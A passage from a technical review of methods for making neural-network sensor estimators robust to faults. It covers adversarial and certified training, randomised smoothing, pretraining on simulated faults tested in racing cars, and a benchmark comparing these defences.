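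$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon \|w\|_*\big)^2$$

The first term on the right is the absolute residual, the estimator's error on the healthy reading. The second is the radius times $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is the furthest that an input error of size 1 can move the estimate, and its formula depends on how one measures the size of an error. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, gave a general version that covers three useful cases:

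| Input errors in the perturbation set | Dual norm of the weights |
|---|---|
| Every reading may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ at once | Sum of the absolute weights |
| The squared errors add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$ | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| The absolute errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$ | Largest absolute weight |

For example, let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and let each reading be off by up to 0.1. The worst errors are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, or the same with all signs reversed. The absolute weights sum to 1, so these errors move the estimate by 0.1. If the estimate was already off by 0.1 in the same direction, it is now off by 0.2, and its squared error is four times as large.

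Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, expanded the square to show the penalty separately. Averaged over the data, the worst-case squared error is

$$\text{mean squared residual} + 2\varepsilon\|w\|_* \times \text{mean absolute residual} + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

Training on random noise also penalizes the weights, but much more weakly. Bishop's result is exact for a linear estimator, where noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ adds $\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2$ to the average squared error. For an estimator that averages 120 readings, this is $\varepsilon^2/360$. Adversarial training with the same limit on each reading adds $\varepsilon^2$ plus the middle term, which is at least 360 times as much.

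### Lasso, ridge and sparse estimators

Statisticians have long used penalties on the weights. Lasso regression adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the squared error, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights instead, which shrinks the weights but seldom makes any of them zero.

Adversarial training that limits the error in each reading separately closely resembles lasso. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost the same weights as they varied the strength of the penalty. They also proved that the two methods give the same solution under certain conditions on the data and the size of the weights. When the limit applies to the sum of the squared errors across all readings, adversarial training resembles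 ridge regression instead.

The resemblance to lasso matters for sensor faults because a sparse estimator may depend heavily on the few sensors it uses. When sensors give the same reading, sensor dropout favours splitting the weight evenly between them. The lasso-like penalty does not favour an even split, because the absolute weights have the same sum either way.

### What happens when the radius is too large

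A large radius can make the estimator useless. Suppose one sensor reads a quantity that is either +1 or −1, and without errors the reading is exact. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the worst-case squared error is

$$(1 - w + \varepsilon w)^2 = \big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)w\big)^2$$

The best weight is 1 (full reliance on the sensor) when $\varepsilon$ is below 1, and 0 (no use of the sensor) when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$, true values of +1 and −1 can both produce a reading of 0. In the worst case, the reading carries no information, and always answering 0 is as good as anything else.

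Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the same happens with any number of inputs. The weights are all zero once

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}$$

where $X$ now contains the inputs of all training examples, $y$ contains their correct outputs, and $\|y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute outputs. The numerator measures how strongly the inputs vary together with the output. If no sensor has much to do with the output, a small radius is enough to make the estimator ignore them all.

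As the radius grows, adversarial training can push the weights to zero suddenly, whereas ridge regression shrinks them gradually as the penalty grows. On the diabetes data, with the limit on the sum of squared errors, adversarial training reduced all ten weights to zero at a radius of about 0.3. An engineer who raises the radius to cover larger faults may see little harm at first and then end up with an estimator that ignores its inputs. The radius that matches the expected errors isn't always the best choice. In some of the group's experiments, training with a different radius gave the lowest error on the perturbed test data.

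### The three sensors under attack

In the earlier example, three sensors measure the same quantity. Their weights must sum to one, and training on healthy data gives 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. The effect of adversarial training on these weights depends on the perturbation set.

| Perturbation set | Penalty | Penalty at 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | Penalty at equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors may err by $\varepsilon$ at once | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
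| Limit on the sum of squared errors | Root of summed squared weights | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| One error budget $\varepsilon$, which may all fall on one sensor | Largest weight | 0.82 | 0.33 |

If every sensor may err by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, the penalty is 1 for all non-negative weights that sum to one, and negative weights raise it. Training can then reduce the worst-case error only by reducing the ordinary residuals, so the weights stay at 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. A bias of 1 on the first sensor still moves the estimate by 0.82. The worst error in this perturbation set is a common-cause fault in which all three sensors read too high, or too low, by the same amount, which shifts the estimate by that amount whatever the weights are.

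If the whole budget may fall on one sensor, the penalty is the largest weight, and training moves the weights towards equal thirds. With normally distributed noise and a budget of 0.1, the first sensor's weight falls from 0.82 to about 0.65. With a budget of about 0.2 or more, the best weights are exactly one third each. A bias of 1 on any sensor then moves the estimate by 0.33, but the typical error on healthy data rises from 0.09 to 0.145.

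The perturbation set thus determines which faults the estimator learns to withstand. The usual choice, a separate limit on the error in each reading, gives this estimator no protection against the failure of a single sensor. Most learned estimators are less restricted because their sensors measure different things and the weights need not sum to one, so training can find combinations of sensors that are less sensitive overall. But the usual set still includes errors on all sensors at once, and training against these may reduce accuracy or protection against a single large fault.

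For a window of readings, an error set that lets any one channel be off by up to $\varepsilon$ at every time step, while the others stay correct, would match a broken sensor more closely. For a linear estimator, the penalty is then the largest sum of absolute weights on any one channel. Training a network this way could involve running PGD on each channel separately and keeping the most damaging result, which takes more computation as the number of channels grows. Xie and Huo studied a related method, group adversarial training, which limits the error on each group of inputs instead of on each input. The readings from one sensor form a natural group, but their version allows errors in every group at the same time.

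### A virtual sensor for fuel injection

Wong, Schneider and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the car supplier Bosch tested these ideas in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020). They trained a network to act as a virtual sensor that estimates how much fuel enters an engine during a short interval. Better estimates improve fuel efficiency and safety.

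The network takes a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from a second sensor, whose value barely changes during the interval. It has one hidden layer of 32 units, so that it is small enough to run on an engine controller. The group used 20,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing, and scaled all inputs and outputs to between 0 and 1. They measured mean relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true value, averaged over the examples.

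PGD could change each reading of the first sensor by up to 1% and each reading of the second by up to 0.1%, limits based on the observed noise. It took ten steps, each a quarter of the limit, which was enough to move a reading from one limit to the other. The experiment therefore tested how much harm ordinary noise could do in its worst possible form, rather than the effect of sensor faults.

The study compared three ways of training the same network. Standard training used the data as recorded, and noise augmentation added random noise within the limits. Certified training minimised a mathematical upper bound on the worst-case error. The table gives the mean relative error on the test data.

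| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| Noise augmentation | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Certified | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

Random noise raised the standard network's error by about two percentage points. PGD perturbations within the same limits made the error more than six times as large. In one plotted example, a change to the readings well within reasonable noise raised the relative error from 4% to 15%.

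Noise augmentation lowered the error under PGD by about a quarter, but that error was still almost five times the clean error. Certified training reduced it to about 1.5 times the clean error, but it raised the clean error to 10.78%, about four percentage points higher than with standard training.

Under random noise, the certified network had the highest error of the three, at 10.89%, worse even than the network with no protection. Noise augmentation had the lowest, at 7.86%, so it is the best choice if the readings contain only random noise within the limits. Certified training helps only if the errors combine in a harmful way, as they would if a small calibration error shifted all the readings of the first sensor together.

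The effects of certified training on robustness and clean accuracy also varied with the amount of fuel. For the smallest fifth of the range, the standard network's error under PGD was 119%, partly because dividing by a small true quantity makes any error look large. Certified training reduced it to 34%. For the largest fifth, certified training reduced the error under PGD from 14.7% to 9.0% but raised the clean error from 2.5% to 6.8%.

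The experiment used PGD only to test the networks, so it does not show how well PGD training would have worked. A network trained on PGD's errors might have had a lower clean error than the certified one, but it would not have been trained for a tight bound.

### Does random noise ever help?

Other tests of random noise gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained one engine-life estimator without noise and another with Gaussian noise added to the data. The noise raised the average error on healthy data from 13.4 to 16.6 cycles, and the error under PGD with a limit of 2% from 47.1 to 65.4 cycles. When the search covered only errors that lowered the estimate, the estimator trained with noise did slightly better, at 32.2 cycles compared with 34.2.

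The same noise helped two related networks that sorted engines into health categories. At the 2% limit, it raised the accuracy of one from 55.9% to 75.3% and of the other from 58.1% to 65.6%. The difference between the classifiers and the estimator may be partly because a classifier's answer changes only when an error pushes it across a category boundary, while any shift in an estimator's output affects its accuracy. The group did not test this explanation.

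*Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (2021) found that training a small estimator, with hidden layers of ten and two units, on noisy rather than noiseless data shrank the range containing all its possible outputs under bounded sensor noise. Training with random noise can therefore reduce an estimator's worst-case error, as it did for fuel injection, but the trained network has to be tested to confirm this.

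### How to compute a certified bound

PGD shows only that an error at least this large is possible. A certified bound limits the error from the other side, by showing that no input error in the perturbation set can cause more. To compute one for an example, the program finds two numbers, $\ell$ and $u$, such that the network's output stays between them for every allowed error:

$$\ell \le f_\theta(X+\delta) \le u \quad \text{for all } \delta \in \mathcal{S}$$

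Since the output cannot leave this range, the worst squared error is at most

$$\max\big((\ell - y)^2,\,(u-y)^2\big)$$

If the true value is 50 and the output must lie between 46 and 57, the squared error is at most 49. Certified training replaces the inner maximum with this bound and minimises the bound like an ordinary error.

The simplest way to find $\ell$ and $u$ is to pass ranges through the network instead of numbers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that this method works well for training image classifiers. However, it treats the units of a layer as independent, which can make the range too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal the input $x$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is twice the first unit minus the second. The output equals $x$, so it also lies between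 0.9 and 1.1. But the range calculation combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, and gives a range from 0.7 to 1.3. This bound is valid but three times as wide as necessary, and the excess can grow with every layer.

For the fuel sensor, Wong and colleagues used a tighter method based on duality. Each hidden unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its graph is a bent line. The method replaces this line with a region bounded by straight lines, which turns the search for the highest output into a linear problem. Every linear maximisation problem has a matching minimisation problem, its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives an upper limit on the original, so the method can compute a bound quickly without solving the problem exactly. Running the method once for the highest output and once for the lowest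 gives $u$ and $\ell$.

The networks were also small enough to calculate the worst case exactly. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and a mixed-integer solver can search the combinations while ruling out most of them. This took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test examples. PGD came close to the exact worst case for all three networks, but this is little evidence that it would for larger ones. The dual bound was 50.09% for the standard network, where the exact figure was 45.63%, and 16.84% for the certified network, where the exact figure was 16.51%. The gap was much smaller for the certified network because its training had made the bound itself small.

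The certified bound of 16.5% covers every combination of input errors within 1% on the first sensor and 0.1% on the second. But it is an average over the 1,000 test examples. The average worst case for the smallest fifth of fuel quantities is 34.5%, and single examples can be worse. The bound also does not apply to other examples or to larger errors. A sensor stuck at one value, or with a bias of 20%, would be far outside the perturbation set.

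### Protecting only the large fuel quantities

Accuracy usually matters more at high fuel quantities than at low ones, so the group trained another network to be robust only for quantities between 0.6 and 1.0 on the normalised scale. Its training error was 0.8 times the ordinary squared error on all the data plus 0.2 times the certified bound on the squared error for high quantities. The low quantities had to stay in the data because the network would have generalised less well without them.

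This recovered most of the lost accuracy. The network's clean error was 6.53% over the whole range, about the same as with standard training. For high quantities, the comparison with the standard network was as follows:

| Training | Clean error, high quantities | Certified worst case, high quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7% | 17.78% |
| Targeted | 3% | 10.69% |

The targeted network remained vulnerable at low quantities. In the smallest fifth of the range, its average worst-case error was 107%, compared with 125% for the standard network and 34.5% for the fully certified one. This tradeoff is explicit, and an engineer can accept it if errors at low quantities do little harm.

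### Certified training for regression since 2020

Most later research on certified training has been on classifiers. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) trained classifiers using sets that fit the possible outputs more closely than simple ranges do, so that a fast program can verify the trained classifiers. Accuracy and guarantees still conflict. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared four methods and found that none was always best. Interval bound propagation gave some of the strongest guarantees when accuracy on clean data was the priority, while two newer methods did better when the guarantee was.

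Some researchers have built worst-case bounds into the training of networks that output numbers, but for other purposes. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find low-cost operating points for power grids with 57 to 793 connection points. Their training reduced the largest possible violation of voltage, current and generator limits over the whole range of electricity demand. They then verified every operating limit, which nobody had done before for grids of this size. The guarantee bounds how far the network's output can violate these limits, but it does not cover errors in the measured demand.

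Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, trained networks to minimise their largest error instead of their average error, and derived error bounds for the entire input range. The method requires a function that a program can evaluate at any input, such as a slow simulation the network is meant to replace. It also assumes that the inputs are correct.

Another approach limits the network's sensitivity through its design. A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if an input error of size $r$ can never move the output by more than $L \cdot r$. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (Tan and Wu, 2023) used such networks to model industrial processes and proved that they can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.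 Ordinary training sets no such limit. In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024), the growth in error under input noise differed more than a hundredfold between types of network trained on the same data.

Unlike the fuel sensor's bound, a Lipschitz bound holds for every input and for errors of any size, but it may be too loose to help with a lasting fault. If error size is the square root of the summed squares, a bias of one standard deviation on 120 readings has a size of about 11. A Lipschitz constant of 1 then guarantees only that the estimate moves by no more than about 11 units. Brau and colleagues also stress that this kind of certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

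Randomised smoothing can certify a network without retraining it. The program adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the network's outputs, and the average changes more slowly than the network itself. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, who describe regression as less explored than classification, derived a simple formula for the error that the averaged estimate can withstand:

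$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, $C$ is the variance of the network's outputs over the noisy copies, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. If the outputs vary a lot, the certified radius $R$ is small. A tighter version also uses the slope of the averaged output.

They tested the tighter version on a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. With a tolerance of 10°, they certified all 100 test images, with an average radius of 0.21. Spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels, this is an error of only 0.0075 per pixel on the normalised scale. The guarantees are also probabilistic because the program estimates $C$ from a limited number of noisy copies. When they checked the certified radii with PGD, two of the 100 were too large. The method would require a lot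 of computation on an engine controller, since the program must run the network on thousands of noisy copies for each certificate.

Other work checks estimators after training. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, computed how far bounded input noise can move estimates of a battery's charge and a turbine's remaining life. *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-Synchronized Distribution System* (2023) looked for the smallest input error that pushes a network's estimate of a power grid's state past an acceptable limit, and compared it with the error permitted in the grid's instruments. If the permitted error is always smaller, the engineer can rely on the estimate to stay within that limit.

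The perturbation sets in such checks can resemble real sensor faults more closely than a small error on every reading does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark from Collins Aerospace with three networks that estimate a component's remaining life. The benchmark allows errors of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs, so a few readings can be badly wrong while the rest stay correct. Verification can show whether a trained network withstands these errors, but if it doesn't, an engineer must still find a way to make it more robust.

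## Can a network learn to repair faulty signals, and does it work in a moving car?

Fault augmentation and adversarial training both teach a network to give correct estimates from faulty readings. A network can also learn to repair the readings first. During pretraining, an early stage of training, it receives corrupted sensor signals and has to output the healthy ones. Engineers then train a small second network to turn the first network's internal results into an estimate. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt and colleagues adapted this method to sensor faults and tested it on their self-driving Lexus.

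Pretraining requires fault-free recordings but not the correct values of what the network will estimate. This is useful for cars because their ordinary sensors produce data on every drive, while measuring a car's sideways motion accurately requires expensive equipment. Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) had to fit a satellite-aided inertial system to each of their three test cars to measure it for *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles*.

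### Learning to fill in blanks

In masked pretraining, a program hides part of the input, usually by setting it to zero, and the network learns to fill in the missing values. Zerveas, Jayaraman and colleagues applied the technique to recordings with several channels in *A Transformer-Based Framework for Multi-Variate Time Series Representation Learning* (2020). They used a transformer, a type of network that computes how much each part of the input should influence every other part.

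The pattern of the blanks determines what the network has to learn. If the program hides scattered single readings, the network can often interpolate from the readings just before and after. If it hides a whole channel, the network must infer the missing signal from the other sensors, as *Is Self-Pretraining really useful to improve diagnosis in medical Time Series?* (2026) explains for medical recordings. An estimator must do the same when a sensor fails.

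The denoising autoencoder, an older technique, corrupts the input and scores the network on how well it reconstructs the entire signal, including the parts that were intact. Masked pretraining usually scores only the hidden parts, so copying the visible parts doesn't improve the score. Some recent models combine the two. *SensOFormer* (2026), a model for particle accelerators, trains on noisy data in which readings, channels and stretches of time are hidden.

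### Why blanks don't prepare a network for offsets

When blanking is the only corruption used in training, every non-blank reading is correct, so training never penalises the network for relying fully on one. A sensor with a constant offset also produces non-blank readings, but they are incorrect.

Suppose the other sensors predict a channel's reading with a typical error of 0.5 standard deviations. If the channel is blank, the best reconstruction is that prediction. If the channel has an offset somewhere between −3 and 3, its reading still contains some information. The variance of the offset is 3 and that of the prediction error is 0.25, so the best weighted average gives the reading a weight of about 0.08 and the prediction about 0.92. An offset of 1 then shifts the repaired value by only about 0.08. A network that has learned to accept every non-blank reading would shift it by the full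 1.

Training on blank inputs can still help somewhat against other faults. Suh and colleagues retrained one of their robot models with a black camera image in 20% of the training examples. This raised the share of tasks completed from 2.7% to 53.0% when the camera overlooking the scene froze, and from 0% to 30.0% when the wrist camera froze.

### Pretraining on simulated faults

Brandt and colleagues kept the masks but changed what happens inside them. They split each batch of training windows into three equal parts and corrupted each part in a different way. After normalisation, the corruptions are:

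| Corruption | Corrupted reading | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $0$ | None, since zero is the channel's average |
| Bias | $x_{t,c} + b_c$ | One offset $b_c$ per channel and window, between −3 and 3 |
| Noise | $x_{t,c} + \varepsilon_{t,c}$ | A new error for every reading, with standard deviation 1 |

The group left out drift, outliers, trimming and scaling because they assumed that a constant offset resembles these faults closely enough over a short window. A slow drift, for instance, barely changes in one second. They note that longer windows may require more types of corruption.

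The masks cover 10% of the readings in each window. A window with 11 channels and 20 time steps has 220 readings, so about 22 are corrupted, slightly more than one channel's worth. The corrupted stretches vary randomly in length, with the average set to 20 steps, the length of the window, so some faults last the whole window and others start or stop partway through.

The network does not receive the masks, only the corrupted window. Its score is the sum of three average squared errors, one for each type of corruption:

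$$L = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{|M_k|} \sum_{(i,t,c) \in M_k} \big(x_{i,t,c} - \hat{x}_{i,t,c}\big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the type of corruption (mean, bias or noise), $M_k$ contains the positions corrupted in that way, $i$ indexes the windows, and $\hat{x}$ is the network's reconstruction. A channel's reconstruction counts only where that channel is corrupted, so the network does best to reconstruct every channel as if it were faulty. It must also avoid relying on a faulty channel when it reconstructs another.

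The main part of the network, the encoder, is a four-layer transformer. It turns the window into 10,240 numbers, which a small output network turns into 220 repaired readings. After pretraining, the group replaced this output network with a new one that outputs a single number, the estimate. They froze the encoder's parameters and trained only the new network on the estimation task. Training the encoder further on healthy windows would have done nothing to preserve its ability to handle faults.

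The finished estimator therefore never outputs a repaired signal. It works if the encoder produces similar numbers for a faulty window and its healthy original, so that the new output network gives similar estimates for both. Pretraining encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, because a good reconstruction score only requires that the healthy signal can be recovered from those numbers.

### Estimating a racing car's lateral velocity

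The group first tested the method on recordings of a 1963 Corvette Grand Sport driven by experts in races and track sessions. The network had to estimate lateral velocity, the speed at which the car moves sideways. Sideslip angle follows from it:

$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{v_y}{v_x}\right)$$

where $v_y$ is lateral and $v_x$ longitudinal (forward) velocity.

The inputs were 11 signals: engine speed, steering-wheel angle, throttle, brake, yaw rate (how fast the car turns), longitudinal and lateral acceleration, and the vertical acceleration of the chassis at each corner. At 20 readings per second, a window of 20 steps covers one second. The group trained on five recordings from a 2013 event at Monterey and tested on a sixth from the same event and five of the same car at another track. They excluded two recordings, one with engine trouble and one in which the car spun. The results therefore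 apply only to driving that stayed under control, and not to spins, when stability control needs a good estimate.

They compared the method with two baselines. One had the same architecture but was trained on lateral velocity without pretraining. The other was pretrained with mean corruption only, which is ordinary masked pretraining. They then corrupted the test data one channel at a time, with an offset of one standard deviation, noise of 0.4 standard deviations, replacement by the mean, or doubling of the signal. Only doubling had no counterpart in pretraining.

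On healthy data, the network pretrained on all three corruptions was more accurate on the familiar track than the network without pretraining, and about as accurate on the new track. It also had the lowest error on both tracks when a signal was offset. Pretraining helped only slightly with noise. When a channel's signal was replaced by its average, the network pretrained on that corruption alone did best, presumably because its pretraining wasn't divided among three corruptions.

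The most surprising result was that, on the new track, an offset hurt this same network more than it hurt the network with no pretraining. Learning to fill in blanks had made the estimator worse at handling a different fault. Unfamiliarity with offsets can't fully explain this, because the network without pretraining had never received one either. Perhaps reconstruction taught the encoder to rely more on relationships between channels, so one wrong channel distorted more of its output, but the group did not test this. When they repeated the training with ten random starting points, the mean-only network's results on faults outside its pretraining varied widely, while the full method's were consistent.

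The group also pretrained networks on every combination of the three corruptions. Networks pretrained without bias corruption gave more variable results under both offsets and doubling. Doubling a normalised reading adds an error equal to the reading itself, typically about one standard deviation, and this error is almost a constant offset when the signal changes little in a second. So although pretraining did not include doubling, bias corruption had covered a very similar fault for slowly changing signals.

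The full method also did better than the baselines when several sensors failed at once. Because the masks are random, some pretraining windows contain two or more faulty channels. But the program draws each channel's offset independently, so pretraining would seldom include a common-cause fault that shifts several channels together. The group lists such coupled errors as a topic for further study.

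The comparison with mean-only pretraining shows that the choice of corruptions matters, since both networks had 600 passes of pretraining through the data and 50 passes of training on the task. But none of the baselines used ordinary fault augmentation, in which a network learns to predict the correct lateral velocity from training data with the same faults added. The comparison therefore doesn't show that repairing signals is better than fault augmentation, which might have done as well with less computation.

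### Numbers from a later test

In their 2026 benchmark, Brandt and colleagues again used the same kind of racing data, now with 22 input channels and all ten fault types. They trained separate networks for each of three recording sessions. The table gives the root mean squared error, in metres per second, for a transformer without and with pretraining on simulated faults. Error under fault is averaged over all channels, fault types and severities.

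| Session | Pretraining | Clean error | Error under fault | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey 2013 | No | 0.112 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| | Yes | 0.148 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Targa 2013 | No | 0.078 | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| | Yes | 0.107 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Targa 2014 | No | 0.082 | 0.16 | 1.95 |
| | Yes | 0.108 | 0.12 | 1.11 |

Pretraining lowered the error under fault by roughly 15% to 25%. Relative degradation improved more, partly because the error on healthy data was about a third higher with pretraining. In the 2025 result, by contrast, pretraining did not reduce accuracy on healthy data. One possible reason for the difference is that the group tuned the ordinary transformer separately for each dataset but reused most of the pretraining settings from 2025. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the method's results on the benchmark's other datasets were much less consistent.

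The worst cases improved more clearly than the average. In all three sessions, some fault at the lowest severity made the ordinary transformer no better than always predicting the average lateral velocity. That fault was probably a stuck sensor, which loses the whole signal even at that severity. The pretrained network did better than this constant prediction under every fault at every severity.

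### What changes when the car steers by the estimate

All of these tests used recordings, so a bad estimate had no effect on the car. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed loop, a controller uses the estimate to steer, which changes the car's motion and the next sensor readings, so an error in the estimate can cause further errors.

A simplified model makes the difference visible. Let $d_t$ be how far the true sideslip angle is from its target at step $t$, and let the controller correct half of the estimated difference $\hat{d}_t$ at every step:

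$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_t$$

With a perfect estimate, any deviation halves at each step. Now suppose that a sensor fault changes the estimate to $\hat{d}_t = r\,d_t + 2°$. The factor $r$ is how strongly the estimate still responds to the car's real motion, and it equals 1 when the response is normal. In a recording of a car that stays on target, the estimate would be wrong by 2° whatever the value of $r$. In closed loop, $r$ makes a large difference:

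| Response $r$ | What happens to the car |
|---|---|
| 1 | It settles 2° from the target |
| 0.5 | It settles 4° from the target |
| 0 | It moves another 1° from the target at every step |

In the first two cases, the car settles where the estimated difference is zero, so the controller detects no problem even though the car is 2° or 4° off. With $r = 0.5$, the estimate's error also doubles from 2° to 4°, because the fault moves the car to a state where the estimator is less accurate. But if the estimate is wrong for only one step, feedback soon corrects the resulting deviation.

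A network that estimates a car's motion can stop tracking it when the car moves outside the range covered by the training data. Schäfke and colleagues trained networks on a compact car and tested them on recordings of a van driving in tight circles. The van's lateral velocity reached about 2 metres per second, higher than any in the training data, but the networks' estimates levelled off at about 1. A Kalman filter, which combined the sensor readings with a physical model of the compact car, was much more accurate, with a typical error of 0.22 metres per second compared with 0.57 for the better network. The sensors in this test were healthy. If a fault pushes a car into such a state, the controller may get little useful information for bringing the car back under control.

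### The runs in the Lexus

For the closed-loop test, Brandt and colleagues had a modified 2019 Lexus LC 500 drive itself at racing speed around a skidpad, a large paved area for testing how cars handle. A network estimated the sideslip angle, and the controller used this estimate in place of a measurement from a physical sensor. The track limits were virtual lines, so the car could cross them without hitting anything.

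Open-loop tests had shown that the sideslip estimate was most sensitive to faults in the wheel speeds, steering angle, yaw rate and longitudinal velocity. In the main experiment, the group corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time by adding heavy noise, adding an offset or replacing its signal with the channel's average. They tested both a pretrained network and a baseline trained directly on sideslip without simulated faults.

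The baseline's first attempt ended after a few seconds of autonomous driving, when the safety driver had to intervene. On the second attempt, noise made the baseline's estimates more erratic, and offsets caused large, lasting errors. The car followed an unstable path and crossed the virtual limits. The pretrained network kept its estimate close to the true angle throughout, and the car followed a stable path.

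The averaged wheel speed did little harm even to the baseline, probably because wheel speeds vary little when a car circles a skidpad. On a road with stops and fast stretches, the same fault could do much more harm.

The group also tested faults in the other important sensors while the pretrained network was in control. The baseline computed estimates from the same readings, but these did not affect the steering. The two networks' estimates can therefore be compared fairly, but the test does not show what the car would have done under the baseline's control.

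With faults in the yaw rate or steering angle, the pretrained network performed much as before. When the group corrupted longitudinal velocity, the car's path became unstable under the pretrained network too, although the baseline's estimates were even worse. Sideslip depends directly on longitudinal velocity, as the formula above shows. The other sensors may also be poor substitutes for it at racing speed, because wheel speeds no longer match the car's speed when the tyres slip. The group suggests giving the most harmful faults more weight in pretraining. This might help if the network has trained too little on faults in this channel, but it would not help if the remaining sensors don't provide the missing information.

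### How far the result reaches beyond one car

The Lexus runs show that a fault in one wheel-speed sensor can destabilise a car that steers by a learned estimate, and that a pretrained network can prevent this under the test conditions. The runs can't establish how often the network would succeed. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 45% after five successful runs, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs, all successful.

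The main comparison also used the same three types of fault as the corruptions in pretraining. It therefore tested whether protection against familiar faults carries over from recordings to a moving car. The results might have been different for an unfamiliar fault, such as a delayed wheel-speed signal.

The Corvette experiment used the same car on a new track, but estimators can lose much more accuracy when the car changes. The networks that Schäfke and colleagues trained on about 18 minutes of driving in the compact car had a typical error of 0.027 metres per second on that car. Without retraining, the error was 0.244 on an SUV and 0.499 on the van, about 9 and 19 times as high, even with every sensor working. The three cars had different tracks and drivers, so the results don't separate the effect of the car from the effect of the driving.

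Simulated faults did little to close this gap. The group added random constant offsets to the accelerometer readings during training to imitate a tilted car or an imprecisely mounted sensor. With these offsets, the error fell by 7% on the van and by 3% on the SUV, though the SUV's drop was within the variation between training runs.

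## How do the methods compare, and what do they cost when sensors are healthy?

Most of the experiments described so far used their own data and faults, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. Brandt and colleagues used MuViS-C, their 2026 benchmark, to directly compare sensor dropout, PGD training and pretraining on simulated faults.

### What MuViS-C measures

The nine datasets come from six fields. Two are for estimating particle pollution in Beijing from the weather and other pollutants. The others cover a battery's charge, heart rate from a wristband, a chemical concentration in a simulated plant, a car's tyre temperature, and lateral velocity in three racing sessions. The datasets range from 1,384 training windows for tyre temperature to 240,500 for the chemical plant.

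Ten faults at twenty severities, from 0.05 to 1, on each of the datasets' 141 channels in turn make 28,200 tests for each kind of model. At severity 1, the faults on a normalised channel are:

- A bias adds 3 to every reading. A drift, straight or curved, starts at 0 and reaches 3 at the end of the window.
- Excess noise has a standard deviation of 3. Outliers of up to 3 in either direction hit 30% of the readings.
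- Scaling triples the readings, either throughout the window or gradually.
- Hard trimming flattens the channel to its average, and soft trimming shrinks it to 40% of its size.
- A stuck sensor outputs a constant 3.

Two faults with the same severity can affect the signal by very different amounts. At a severity of 0.05, trimming changes only readings almost three standard deviations from the average, while a stuck sensor has already lost its whole signal.

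Brandt and colleagues summarise the tests with three measures. Suppose a network estimates a temperature with a clean error of 2°, and always answering with the average temperature would give an error of 6°. One fault on two channels produces these errors:

| Severity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on channel A | 2.5° | 3° | 4° | 5° |
| Fault on channel B | 3° | 5° | 7° | 10.5° |

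- **Mean error under fault** is the average of all eight errors, 5°.
- **Relative degradation** is that average divided by the clean error, 5/2 = 2.5.
- **Crossing severity** is the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the network no better than the constant answer. Here it is 0.75, because of channel B.

The two averages give every channel the same weight, so a dataset with many unimportant channels looks easy. The chemical plant has 33 channels, and faults there raised the error of six of the nine models in the benchmark by only about 1%. Crossing severity depends on the worst combination of fault and channel, which an average can hide.

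The group combined results across datasets using the geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the product of the nine values. A doubled error on one dataset and a halved error on another therefore cancel out.

### Three treatments for one transformer

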